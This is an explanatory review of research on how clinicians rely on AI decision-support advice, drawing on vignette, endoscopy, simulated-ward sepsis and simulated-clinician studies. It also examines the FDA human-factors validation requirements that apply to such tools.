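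In the dosing experiment, doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained recommendations more closely. General enthusiasm for AI and years of experience were at most very weakly associated with how closely doctors followed the advice. A team that asked doctors which explanation format they found useful would therefore have learned little about which one would influence them.

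When the advised dose was lower than the doses doctors chose unaided, their prescriptions became more alike, but when it was higher, they became more varied. Perhaps some doctors accept a high dose and others resist it, though the experiment did not test this. The result matters for hospitals that hope AI will make care more uniform.

Without a standard for the correct dose, the experiment can show that the AI changed the doses doctors chose, but not whether their patients would have been better off.

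### Right advice rejected and wrong advice accepted

When a biopsy can establish the right answer, researchers can check clinicians' answers against it. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer, and endoscopists use a camera to check it for early tumours. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study similar to the reader studies used in imaging, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 22 endoscopists to 96 videos, with and without an AI that marks suspicious areas. The breakdown covers 1,034 pairs of answers.

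| Endoscopist without AI | AI | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 629 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 86 | 154 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 79 |

In 165 pairs (15.95%), the endoscopist gave a wrong answer despite correct guidance. In 154 of these, the endoscopist was also wrong without the AI. With correct guidance, endoscopists corrected only 86 of 240 wrong answers (36%). With wrong guidance, they changed 20 of 70 right answers to wrong ones (29%). Under-reliance was the more common problem, mainly because the AI was right 85% of the time, so endoscopists had many more chances to ignore correct guidance than to be misled.

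If endoscopists had always followed the AI, their accuracy would have risen from 74.5% to 85.1%, a gain of 10.6 points. Roser and colleagues suggest that such "blind trust" would have added about 16% more correct assessments, but this doesn't subtract the 55 answers that endoscopists got right against wrong guidance. Of 710 initially correct answers, 31 (4.4%) became wrong. The paper's abstract gives this figure as 9%, but according to the detailed results, 9% is the share of all changes of mind in which an endoscopist abandoned a right answer despite correct guidance.

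The paper attributes the rejected guidance to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it performs well. That may explain some of the 154 persistent errors, but it is less convincing for the 11 cases in which an endoscopist was right, the AI agreed, and the endoscopist then gave the wrong answer. People who watch the same video twice sometimes change their minds for no particular reason. In interviews, endoscopists often could say only that the AI's suggestion "did not feel right", although they rated the system's usability as good or excellent.

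Endoscopists in the study watched half of the videos first without AI and then with it, and the other half in the reverse order. When they rewatched videos without the AI, their confidence fell but their accuracy did not. They may have remembered what the AI had marked, or watching twice may itself have helped. In either case, the improvement from a first viewing without AI to a second viewing with it could overstate how much the AI helped.

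Over-reliance is hard to measure too, because a doctor may make the same mistake as an AI without having copied it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to estimate how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In a random selection of consultations, a diagnostic assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the others, it still produced suggestions but hid them from the doctor.

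When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong and visible, doctors put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, they gave the same diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), so the first figure alone would overstate over-reliance. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), which neither establishes over-reliance nor rules out a large amount of it.

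The results for correct suggestions make over-reliance more plausible. Doctors put the right diagnosis first in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) when they could see the correct suggestion and in 47 of 73 (64%) when they could not. Showing a suggestion raised agreement with it by about 18 percentage points when it was right and about 17 when it was wrong. The figures are unadjusted and the sample was small, but there is no sign in them that doctors could tell good suggestions from bad.

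The assistant still helped overall, since it was right more often than wrong. Doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6). The difference for the doctor's first choice alone was 9.2 points and not statistically significant. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

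Several features of the study probably make the assistant look better than it is. Doctors without it could not look anything up, which they would do in their own surgeries. The cases were deliberately difficult. GPT-4o models generated both the patient's speech and the assistant's diagnoses, which may have made the patients easier for the assistant to understand. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is also among the authors' affiliations.

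The most striking result, and the least dependable, is that the assistant seemed to raise accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lower it by 8 points in the easiest. Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that unassisted doctors in this study often got wrong. A case that a few of them missed through bad luck therefore counted as hard, which made the assisted doctors look better by comparison. The same effect in reverse makes the assistant look harmful in easy cases. The authors treat this analysis as a source of hypotheses.

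In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) planted errors in 11 of 21 AI recommendations and told participants after each case whether the AI had been right. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the right ones. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations on average, but lower trust did not reliably lead to rejection.

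The sample cannot show how often doctors would accept such advice. Of the 68 participants, 59 were nurses, and many nurses would not make these diagnoses in their own work. The nine physicians made only 99 decisions on wrong advice in total. All 68 participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody independently checked their credentials. The pilot had no group that diagnosed the cases unaided, so it is unclear how many of the accepted errors participants would have made anyway.

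### Software in place of clinicians

Clinicians are expensive and hard to recruit, and some researchers have replaced them with software. The Madrid study, by contrast, used real doctors and simulated patients. When the doctors are simulated, a programmer has to decide in advance how they respond to advice.

Hofmann (2026), in *AI-supported clinical decision-making*, built 27 artificial doctors by combining three levels (0.3, 0.6 and 0.9) of each of three traits. Competence, o, is the chance that the doctor's first answer is right. Certainty, c, is the chance that the doctor doesn't reverse that answer out of self-doubt. Trust, t, is the chance that the doctor adopts the AI's answer when their answers conflict. Each artificial doctor made 10,000 choices between a right and a wrong answer, with no patients or case descriptions.

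These rules are simple enough to work out by hand. An unaided doctor ends up right if she starts right and keeps her answer, or starts wrong and reverses it, so her accuracy is

q = oc + (1 − o)(1 − c).

If the AI is right with probability α, and its errors are independent of hers, her accuracy with it is

q + t(α − q).

A doctor with competence 0.9 and certainty 0.3 has an unaided accuracy of 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34. With trust of 0.9 and an AI that is right 90% of the time, this rises to 0.34 + 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.84, an increase of about 150%. Hofmann reports gains of about this size for such doctors. Under the formula, the AI raises the accuracy of every doctor who is less accurate than it is and lowers the accuracy of every doctor who is more accurate, and trust determines by how much. This follows from the assumptions, regardless of how real doctors behave.

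Some of the published results are hard to reconcile with the stated rules. The median improvement falls from 28.1% with an AI that is right half the time to 15.5% with one that is right 60% of the time, although a more accurate AI should always be more useful under these rules. The code may differ from its description.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. In Madrid, doctors who couldn't see the assistant's wrong suggestion still made the same mistake 40% of the time, presumably because some cases mislead both doctors and the assistant. An AI that tends to make the same mistakes as a doctor will correct fewer of her errors than the formula predicts.

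Hofmann also simulated an AI that states its confidence, and found further gains. The AI's average confidence was 0.8 when it was right and 0.3 when it was wrong, and the artificial doctors' trust rose and fell with it. At those averages, a doctor with baseline trust of 0.9 adopts 96% of right answers that conflict with her own and 21% of wrong ones. The simulation therefore assumed an ability to tell good advice from bad, which experiments with real clinicians try to measure. In the sepsis experiment, by contrast, physicians who saw a single recommendation moved towards that exact treatment about as much whether it was good or poor.

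In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) connected simulated psychologists to a working display. An AI estimates the severity of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from recorded interviews. The simulated psychologist then confirms the estimate, raises or lowers it, or defers the decision. The team generated 480,000 simulated decisions from 276 interviews, under 48 combinations of display settings and psychologist types.

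Their main finding is that requiring an extra confirmation step before an override raises acceptance of the AI by 22.9 percentage points. This result largely follows from the published algorithm, which assigns a weight of 0.7, 0.5 or 0.2 to confirming, depending on the patient's risk score, and other preset weights to overriding. It converts the weights into probabilities, adds some random variation, and draws an action. If the action is an override whose probability is below a "friction" threshold, the algorithm changes it to a confirmation.

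In an invented case, the weights are 0.5 for confirming and 0.3 for moving the estimate down, with no random variation. The simulated psychologist overrides with probability 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The extra step changes nothing at a threshold of 0.3, so acceptance stays at 62.5%, but at 0.4 it turns every override into a confirmation and acceptance rises to 100%. In this algorithm, the extra step can raise acceptance but never lower it, and the programmer's choice of threshold determines by how much. Real psychologists might click through the step without thinking, or become so annoyed that they stop using the tool.

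Acceptance also depended heavily on the type of psychologist the team specified, and ranged from about 94% for one inclined to err towards safety to about 39% for one inclined to avoid escalation. Higher acceptance does not mean better decisions, particularly as the AI's probabilities for PTSD were poorly calibrated. Cenacchi and colleagues also argue that the extra step hardly slows the work, because 95% of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds. No psychologist could read the screen in that time, so the figure reflects the speed of the software.

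Such a run is good at finding other problems, such as a button that fails or a log that omits an override, because the software operates the actual display and can do so thousands of times overnight. Simulation can also show which assumptions matter most, and so what to measure first in real clinicians. Cenacchi and colleagues recommend a small pilot with clinicians, after which researchers would adjust the artificial clinicians to match and run the simulation again. The results would then be more realistic for the display in the pilot, but researchers would still have to guess how clinicians respond to a new one.

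### What the screen leaves out

Testing with real clinicians removes the need for that guess, but they take part under favourable conditions, with the advice in front of them and little else to do. The doctors in Madrid worked from home, with instructions to use a headset and find a quiet place without interruptions. In the sepsis experiment, half of the physicians finished everything within 18 minutes. Almost nobody overlooks the advice under these conditions. Simulating the sepsis task in a physical ward brings back some of the competing demands of clinical work.

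The decisions also have no consequences. A dangerous dose set on a screen harms nobody, and a doctor who rejects good advice doesn't have to explain herself to a colleague or a court. This could distort the results in either direction. Responsibility for a real patient could make a doctor check the advice more carefully, or it could make her follow it because an override would be harder to defend if things went badly.

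A doctor treating a real patient can also give a little fluid, see how the patient responds, and decide again. Nagendran and colleagues point out that their cases did not allow this. Sivaraman and colleagues partly made up for this limitation by offering conditional plans, such as a small amount of fluid followed by a vasopressor if the fluid has no effect, but physicians still never saw the response.

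The participants may not be typical either. Sivaraman and colleagues recruited from lists of 1,691 physicians, and 247 took part, most of them academics. Doctors who dislike AI enough to ignore it on the ward are probably less likely to join a study about it.

The AI's advice in these experiments is often wrong because researchers planted errors in it or chose cases that are hard for the AI.

| Experiment | Source of the wrong advice | Share of advice that was wrong |
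|---|---|---|
| Sivaraman and colleagues, single recommendation | Model's own output on complex cases | 68% not optimal |
| Roser and colleagues | AI's own errors | 15% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Assistant's own errors on difficult cases | 38% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Planted by the researchers | 52% |

If the assistant in Madrid had been wrong only 5% of the time, the 140 assisted consultations would have included about seven wrong suggestions, far too few to measure over-reliance. But frequent errors can change how people behave, especially when they learn the right answer after each case, as they did in Choudhury and colleagues' pilot. Someone who has just seen the AI fail in five cases out of ten has good reason to check the eleventh. An experiment with 20 cases cannot show how carefully the same person would check after months of sound advice.

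## Physical simulation of the ward

In a simulated ward, the AI display is one of several sources of information. The doctor can also examine a mannequin, read the chart, watch the monitor and question a nurse, and she has to decide which of these deserve her time. Researchers keep much of the control they have with on-screen cases, because they can give every doctor the same patients and planted errors.

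In *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Lyell, Lustig and colleagues argue that simulation testing is useful even though it cannot show how patients fare. Researchers can compare clinicians' decisions and intended treatments with a standard such as a clinical guideline, and they can give wrong advice on purpose, which would be unethical on a real ward. Lyell and colleagues think a simulation needs to capture only the essentials of the decision, as long as clinicians have the information and tools they would expect at work.

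In their own example, which used no mannequin, 34 medical students each diagnosed nine patients from a short description and a chest X-ray on a screen. Some cases came with findings that the researchers had written and presented as the AI's. The students were right in 60% of cases without findings, 81% with correct findings and 49% with incorrect ones, although the instructions told them to double-check the software every time. But doctors normally read X-rays on a screen. The case for building a whole ward depends on decisions such as how to treat sepsis, for which a doctor has to gather information at the bedside and from other people.

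### How researchers build one

The team first chooses the decision it wants to observe and writes a script around it. Lamé and Dixon-Woods (2020), in *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety*, suggest borrowing medical teachers' templates, which cover the patient's details, the equipment, the order of events, who else is in the room and how they behave. Anyone who plays a colleague needs training, because if a nurse sounds worried in front of one doctor and relaxed in front of the next, the doctors face different tests. A pilot run then shows whether events follow the script.

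At Imperial College, three doctors on the research team wrote six patient scenarios in which sepsis had a cause common in UK intensive care, such as pneumonia or urinary infection. They gave each scenario a safe and an unsafe version of the AI's recommendation. One unsafe recommendation was a steep increase in vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. One member of the team played the bedside nurse for every participant and could give only standard answers.

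Planted errors have to be frequent enough to measure but not so frequent that clinicians stop taking the tool seriously. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a compromise for an on-screen experiment on emergency trauma care, in which each participant received nine correct and three incorrect recommendations. At an error rate of 2%, each of the 38 physicians at Imperial College would have had to treat 100 patients for the study to produce the same 76 unsafe recommendations. That would have taken each physician nine hours, at their average of 5.4 minutes per patient.

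During the session, researchers can film participants, record their actions on checklists, or measure signs of stress such as cortisol. In a debrief afterwards, participants explain their decisions and learn about any deception. Lamé and Dixon-Woods warn that deception can distress people. In one published scenario, an actor playing a senior clinician orders the wrong drug, and the simulated patient dies if the participant gives it. The Imperial College team told its physicians at the end that the recommendations were synthetic, so that the experience would not affect their opinion of real AI tools.

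### Physical, task and psychological fidelity

Physical fidelity is how closely a simulation resembles a real patient, while task fidelity, or "functional task alignment", is how much participants have to do what the real work requires. People often call a simulation "high-fidelity" because it has an expensive mannequin, but this refers only to physical fidelity. Lamé and Dixon-Woods give the example of a chicken breast for practising ultrasound-guided needle insertion. It looks nothing like a patient but behaves more like human tissue under ultrasound than a sophisticated mannequin does.

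*A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* defines psychological fidelity as how closely a simulation reproduces the real task's demands on perception and thought. Researchers can check it by comparing where people look and how hard they think in the simulation and in the real task. According to *The impact of contextualization on immersion in healthcare simulation*, others use the term for how far participants accept the scene as real. A doctor may find a simulated ward entirely believable but still have far less to attend to than on a real night shift.

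A test in a realistic room may still not cover the decision of interest. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* (Oh, Kim and Jang, 2026) tested a monitoring system with 22 intensive care nurses in a room arranged like a nurse station. The AI gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of cardiac arrest. All the nurses found the current score, but only 55% found its trend and only 45% managed to set the alarm limits, whose button was hard to see. Six nurses failed the critical task of confirming an alarm's severity, partly because the colours differed from those in the system they knew.

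Designers can act on all of these findings, but no task required a nurse to decide what to do about a patient with a high score or to notice that a score was wrong, so the test provides no evidence about reliance on the scores. Some studies use the word "simulation" without using a physical room. *Bridging the experience gap*, a 2026 study of language model advice for junior anaesthetists, describes itself as simulation-based, but the participants worked through written scenarios away from patients.

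### The Imperial College experiment

The experiment by Festor and colleagues tested reliance on AI advice. The 38 intensive care physicians ranged from junior doctors to consultants, and 21% had some experience of AI research. Each saw six patients, four with safe advice and two with unsafe advice, making 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. The team told the physicians beforehand that the AI had performed well on past patients' records but that nobody had yet tested it on current patients.

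The physician read a handover note and a paper chart, looked at the monitor and examined the mannequin as she saw fit. The nurse then asked her for the coming hour's fluid and noradrenaline rates. She gave her doses, rated her confidence, and said whether she wanted help from a senior doctor or, if she was senior herself, a second opinion. After seeing the AI's recommendation, she answered the same questions again. She then said whether she would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The briefing explained that she could disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous enough to stop.

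| | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Physician asked for senior help or a second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |
| Average change in fluid dose | 40 ml/h | 80 ml/h |
| Average change in noradrenaline dose | 0.08 mcg/kg/min | 0.01 mcg/kg/min |

Physicians could clearly tell most of the unsafe advice from the safe. The 95% confidence intervals for stopping were 75–91% for unsafe advice and 21–37% for safe advice. These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats the 228 trials as independent although each physician contributed six.

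Physicians either stopped or referred to a senior colleague 92% of the unsafe recommendations. The paper's abstract compares this with 29% for safe advice, but that figure excludes requests for help. Since physicians asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, the equivalent figure for safe advice must lie between 36% and 65%. Counting a request for help as a success also assumes that the senior colleague would have answered in time and noticed the error, which the experiment did not test.

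That assumption matters most for doctors with less than five years' experience in intensive care. These junior doctors asked for help in 70% of trials, and senior doctors in 28%. Juniors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations on their own, compared with 83% for seniors. One of these two figures is probably slightly off, because they cannot average to the reported overall rate of 83%. Counting requests for help, juniors dealt with 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors with 91%. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may suit junior doctors only where they can reach a senior doctor.

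Advice sometimes influenced physicians even when they rejected it. Physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of all trials, and their noradrenaline doses moved further after unsafe advice than after safe advice, probably because the unsafe doses were so far from their own. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion. A doctor may therefore stop a dangerous infusion and still choose a worse dose than she would have without the AI, and evaluators who only count stopped recommendations would score this as a success.

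In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians (5%), both junior, went from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 18%. The nurse was a researcher whom the physicians had no reason to defer to. A consultant, or a nurse who had worked with them for years, might have been more persuasive.

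### What the physicians looked at

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses connected to a laptop in a small backpack. The equipment gave usable data for only 19 physicians, six of them senior, so the gaze results mostly describe junior doctors. The team measured attention by counting fixations, moments when the eye rests on one spot.

Physicians fixated on the AI screen 37% more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice (about 960 times on average, compared with 700). They did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin significantly more often. *The Cognitive Transaction*, a 2026 research agenda for AI in anaesthesia, appears to describe this experiment but reports no reliable increase in attention when advice was unsafe. That is true only of the chart, monitor and mannequin.

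The screen also displayed four explanations: how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five pieces of patient data that counted most, and three influential past cases. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports no significant difference in how much doctors looked at the explanations when the advice was safe and when it was unsafe. One would expect them to look more when it was unsafe if they used explanations to find out what is wrong with a recommendation. The paper concludes that explanations may offer little protection against bad advice.

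The data do not support so strong a conclusion. Average fixations on the explanations were 25% higher with unsafe advice (94 compared with 75), and the team calculated afterwards that its sample was too small to establish such a difference. Each patient's explanations were the same for safe and unsafe advice, so a physician who studied them closely would probably have found little to expose the error. A real model's explanation might show that it had misread a blood result. The experiment suggests that physicians can reject extreme doses without much help from explanations, but it is weak evidence about explanations that reflect the model's actual mistake.

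Physicians rated the explanations as useful overall (3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4), but their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at each explanation. Similarly, in the same team's dosing vignettes, such ratings did not predict how closely doctors followed the advice.

The gaze data are also relevant to fidelity. After adjustment for how much of the physician's view each object filled, the monitor drew 12.5 times as much gaze as chance would predict, the AI screen 6.5 times, and the mannequin 1.3 times, which was not significantly different from chance. The mannequin therefore seems to have supplied little visual information for this decision, though it may have made the scene more believable. A real patient, whose colour and breathing change, might well have drawn more attention.

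### How the design affects the results

The 83% applies to extreme errors, which are easier to spot than subtle ones, in fairly typical patients. The team invented the recommendations but took its definition of unsafe advice from *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which defined four clinical hazards for the AI Clinician, a real dosing model. A real model may be more likely to fail on unusual patients, whom doctors also find difficult, so its errors could be even harder to catch. The eye-tracking paper therefore treats the 17% of extreme advice that physicians let through as a lower bound on how often they would follow dangerous advice.

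The trauma experiment did the opposite, placing its errors in cases where the right treatment was a borderline call. This is more realistic, but a clinician who accepts a borderline recommendation hasn't necessarily done anything unsafe. A test that included both kinds of error and reported them separately would be more informative than a test with only one.

Festor and colleagues gave every physician a safe recommendation in the first case to establish some trust in the tool. A single good recommendation is a short track record, and the physicians knew that nobody had tested the AI on current patients, so they may have been more suspicious than doctors who have used a tool for months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists saw ten correct suggestions about mammograms before any wrong ones. Of the next 40 suggestions,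 12 were wrong, close to the one in three at Imperial College. Even very experienced radiologists read only 46% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were wrong, compared with 82% when they were correct. The longer run of correct advice may have contributed to this drop, but a wrong category on a mammogram is probably much harder to spot than an extreme dose.

The team allowed 45 minutes for six patients but set no deadline, and each physician had one patient and one question at a time. As in the on-screen experiments, physicians could not overlook the advice, so the results provide no evidence about non-use and probably overstate how carefully a busy doctor would read the screen.

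The question about stopping describes a machine that gives the drug unless somebody intervenes, but most decision support only advises. If a distracted doctor does nothing, the patient stays on the current dose with an advisory tool but gets the new dose with an automatic one. The same lapse could be harmless in one system and dangerous in the other, so the 83% cannot be applied to both without further testing.

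The prescribing task also differed from normal practice. Intensive care doctors usually set a target, such as a minimum blood pressure, and the bedside nurse adjusts the dose to reach it. Festor and colleagues argue that AI tools for sepsis recommend doses directly, so doctors who use them will have to think in doses. That is reasonable, but the physicians were still learning an unfamiliar way to prescribe while they judged the AI. They also could not change the patient's antibiotics or sedation. As in the vignettes, they could not see the effect of one dose before choosing the next.

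The 29% of safe recommendations that physicians would have stopped are harder to interpret. Before seeing any advice, the physicians with gaze data chose fluid doses that differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 ml/h. Some of them would presumably have objected to one another's prescriptions just as often. No group judged the same doses as a colleague's proposal, so we cannot tell how much of the 29% reflects distrust of AI. However, doctors in the pilot had agreed with 93% of the labels, so the participants seem to have been considerably more wary than those doctors.

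### If unsafe advice were rarer

Suppose a hospital installs a tool whose advice is unsafe 2% of the time, and its doctors respond as the physicians did in the simulation. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 20 would be unsafe. The doctors would stop about 17 of these (0.83 × 20) and miss about three. They would also stop about 284 of the 980 safe recommendations (0.29 × 980).

In the simulation, roughly 63 of the 107 recommendations that physicians stopped were unsafe (59%). In the illustration, 17 of 301 were unsafe (less than 6%), even though the doctors are just as good at recognising unsafe advice. The hospital would have prevented 17 dangerous doses, but on 284 occasions doctors would have spent time rejecting acceptable advice and the patient would have lost whatever benefit it offered.

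There are good reasons to doubt that these rates would hold. Doctors who found that only one in 18 of their interventions was necessary would probably intervene less. If they stopped only 10% of safe recommendations and 50% of unsafe ones (again, invented figures), they would reject 98 safe recommendations instead of 284 but miss ten unsafe ones instead of three. They might also stop looking at the screen.

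Experience would not necessarily lead clinicians to a sensible balance, because they would seldom find out whether they had been right. A patient with sepsis can get worse after a good dose or recover after a poor one.

### Interruptions and working units

Researchers can add some of the missing pressure. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* describes a laboratory built to resemble an outpatient chemotherapy unit, with beds, infusion equipment and a computerised ordering system. The team used it to observe how interruptions affected nurses checking and giving drugs. In a 2025 experiment, *Testing a Computational Model of Interruptions*, participants acted as nurses discharging patients from intensive care. They interrupted one another while the researchers varied the deadline and how much an error mattered. Neither study involved AI,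 but the same methods could show whether doctors interrupted halfway through a decision still stop 83% of extreme doses.

Testers can also run the simulation on the ward itself, which researchers call in situ simulation. For *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration*, nurses and midwives on duty in four English hospital trusts prepared and gave a simulated infusion of an antifungal drug amid the usual noise and demands, while observers recorded their errors. Lamé and Dixon-Woods also cite an emergency department that ran unannounced simulations during normal shifts and discovered hazards it had not known about. However, these exercises take staff away from patients and may disturb patients nearby.

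Tests of this kind seem to be rare for AI displays. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review from September 2026, found that only one of 20 studies had used simulation before launch. That study gave written cases to 14 physicians in Japan, who raised concerns about alert fatigue and disruption to their work. *The Cognitive Transaction* calls for realistic simulations in which the patient's data change as the case unfolds. Such simulations would address one of the main gaps in the Imperial College experiment, but they would make doctors harder to compare, because each decision changes what happens next. Festor and colleagues avoided sequential decisions for this reason.

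### Whether more realism changes the result

Lamé and Dixon-Woods describe one case, unrelated to AI, in which the setting seems to have affected the results. In an on-screen experiment, people made fewer errors with a new system of drug labels. When other researchers tried the labels in a simulated medicine room, nurses worked faster with them, but their error rate did not change significantly. Perhaps nurses who handle real packages have other ways to catch a mistake. But the second study compared the same room before and after a three-month gap, without a control group, and the nurses made few errors to begin with.

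The sepsis experiments are even harder to compare. AI advice shifted doses by broadly similar amounts in the Imperial College team's vignettes and in its simulated ward, but the vignette experiment compared different groups of doctors, while the simulation compared each doctor's doses before and after the advice.

Most other research on fidelity concerns training. According to *Interprofessional simulation as an enhancement of psychological fidelity*, evidence is mixed on whether greater fidelity helps people learn. *From Realism to Learner Engagement*, a 2026 paper, cites studies in which simulations with limited physical realism produced emotional and bodily responses similar to those in real care. This suggests that an actor playing a frightened relative, or a second patient who needs attention, might add more realism than a better mannequin. The studies don't show that such additions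 would change reliance on AI, because learning a skill and judging advice are different tasks.

For now, Lamé and Dixon-Woods recommend cautiously generalising the direction of an effect, but not its size, from a simulation to real care. On that basis, the Imperial College results support expecting intensive care doctors to stop extreme doses more often than ordinary ones, but they don't support a forecast of 83%.

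A direct test of realism would randomly assign doctors to judge the same patients and the same advice either on a laptop or in a simulated ward. If they stopped unsafe advice equally often in both, teams could spend money on a simulated ward only when studying teamwork and attention. If the results differed, researchers would still need to learn which setting was closer to practice by following a tool from simulation into clinical use, as a team in Wisconsin did with decision support for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

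## The usability evidence that regulators ask for

Another reason for medical device companies to run simulated-use tests is that a regulator may want to see the results before the product goes on sale. This applies only to software that the law treats as a medical device, which excludes some decision-support software. In the US, many devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

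FDA sets out its expectations mostly in nonbinding guidance. The legal duty comes from its quality management regulation, which incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. Under the standard's design rules, manufacturers must include usability among the requirements for a new device. No type of device is by definition exempt from human factors work or subject to it, according to *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a July 2026 FDA event for manufacturers. Manufacturers follow their own procedures to decide when to run a validation test.

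### From a task to a test scenario

The work starts with a use-related risk analysis, a table in which the manufacturer lists what users do with the device and what could go wrong at each step. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), of FDA's human factors team, showed the table's columns in their slides for the July event. For each task, the manufacturer enters the possible use error, the hazardous situation it would create, and the harm and its severity. The manufacturer then records whether the task is critical, what measure reduces the risk, and how a test will check that the measure works.

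The table below applies a shortened version to an invented product that, like the Imperial College display, recommends fluid and noradrenaline rates for the next hour.

| User task | Possible use error | Possible harm | Critical | Risk control | Check in the validation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the recommended noradrenaline rate | Reads 0.05 as 0.5 mcg/kg/min | Tenfold overdose, dangerously high blood pressure | Yes | Current rate shown beside the recommended one, warning before a large change | Doctor sets the next hour's rate for a simulated patient |
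| Check how recent the data are | Misses that the last blood pressure reading is three hours old | A dose that no longer suits the patient | Yes | Time of the last reading beside the recommendation | Simulated patient with an old reading |
| Know which patients the tool is for | Uses it for a child, although it is only for adults | Wrong dose | Yes | Warning on the screen and in the instructions | Question about suitable patients |
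| Judge whether the recommendation suits the patient | Accepts a large volume of fluid for a patient with a failing heart | Fluid in the lungs | Yes | Reasons for the recommendation, training | Simulated patient with an unsafe recommendation |
| Change the colours of a graph | Picks an unwanted colour | None | No | None | None |

In the first row, a doctor means to follow the recommendation but sets the pump to 0.5, and the patient's blood pressure rises high enough to strain the heart or cause bleeding in the brain. That harm would be serious, so the task is critical even if the mistake is rare. Suppose two of six doctors misread the decimal in a formative test. The designers put the current rate next to the recommended one, add the warning, and retest the screen with other doctors. For the validation test, they write a scenario in which a doctor has to treat a patient for the next hour.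 Nobody mentions the decimal, and an observer notes the rate she sets.

FDA wants manufacturers to keep updating the table during design. If a doctor in a formative test overlooks an old blood pressure reading that the designers had not thought about, the manufacturer adds the second row to the table and a scenario to the validation test.

The validation test takes place once the design is final. Under FDA's 2016 guidance, the participants should resemble the intended users, receive the same training as real users, and carry out the critical tasks in realistic conditions. Maiorana added at the July event that the tasks should follow the order of normal work. Observers record use errors, difficulties and close calls, in which someone makes a mistake but corrects it before it could do harm. They then ask the participants what went wrong and why. They cannot observe whether someone knows that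 a tool is only for adults, so they test this with a question.

FDA's revision of August 2026 reportedly left this process largely unchanged, so the 2016 advice on test design probably still holds.

The fourth row of the table is the hardest to fit into this process. A manufacturer might leave it out, arguing that judging the advice is medical practice rather than use of the device, although misjudging the advice could do as much harm as misreading a dose.

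### What a clean result from 15 users proves

FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each major group of users, so a display for both doctors and nurses would need 30. The number draws on Laura Faulkner's *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), an experiment in which 60 people used a web-based timesheet. She repeatedly drew random groups from these users and counted how many of the known problems each group had encountered. Groups of 15 found 97% of the problems on average and never less than 90%, while one group of five found only 55%. The experiment did not involve medicine, and it measured how many of a program's problems a group finds, not how often each problem occurs.

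The second question needs a different calculation. Suppose none of 15 doctors misreads the noradrenaline rate. By the same reasoning as for think-aloud tests, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^15, where p is the probability that any one doctor misreads it. The largest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 0.181.

None of the 15 doctors misread the rate, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 18% (one-sided 95% confidence bound). One misreading would have raised the bound to about 28%. To bring the bound below 5%, the manufacturer would need to test 59 doctors with no failures.

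The same bound applies to reliance. Physicians in the Imperial College simulation let 17% of the extreme recommendations stand. If 15 physicians with that failure rate each judged one such recommendation, there would be a 6% chance (0.83^15) that all of them stopped it and the test did not reveal the problem.

Testing 15 doctors on four scenarios each provides less evidence than testing 60 doctors once, because a doctor who misreads one decimal is more likely to misread the next. The participants also aren't a random sample of future users. They have agreed to take part, know they are being watched, and are probably less tired than a doctor on a night shift. The error rate on a real ward could therefore exceed even the 18% upper limit.

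For these reasons, FDA recommends analysing the results qualitatively, and there is no pass mark. If one doctor in 15 sets a rate of 0.5, the manufacturer has to find out why, not just report a success rate of 93%. If she could not make out the decimal point, the designers should change the screen and test it again. But if the simulated pump had a keypad that no hospital uses, the test may have caused the error. The manufacturer also has to explain why any remaining risk is acceptable.

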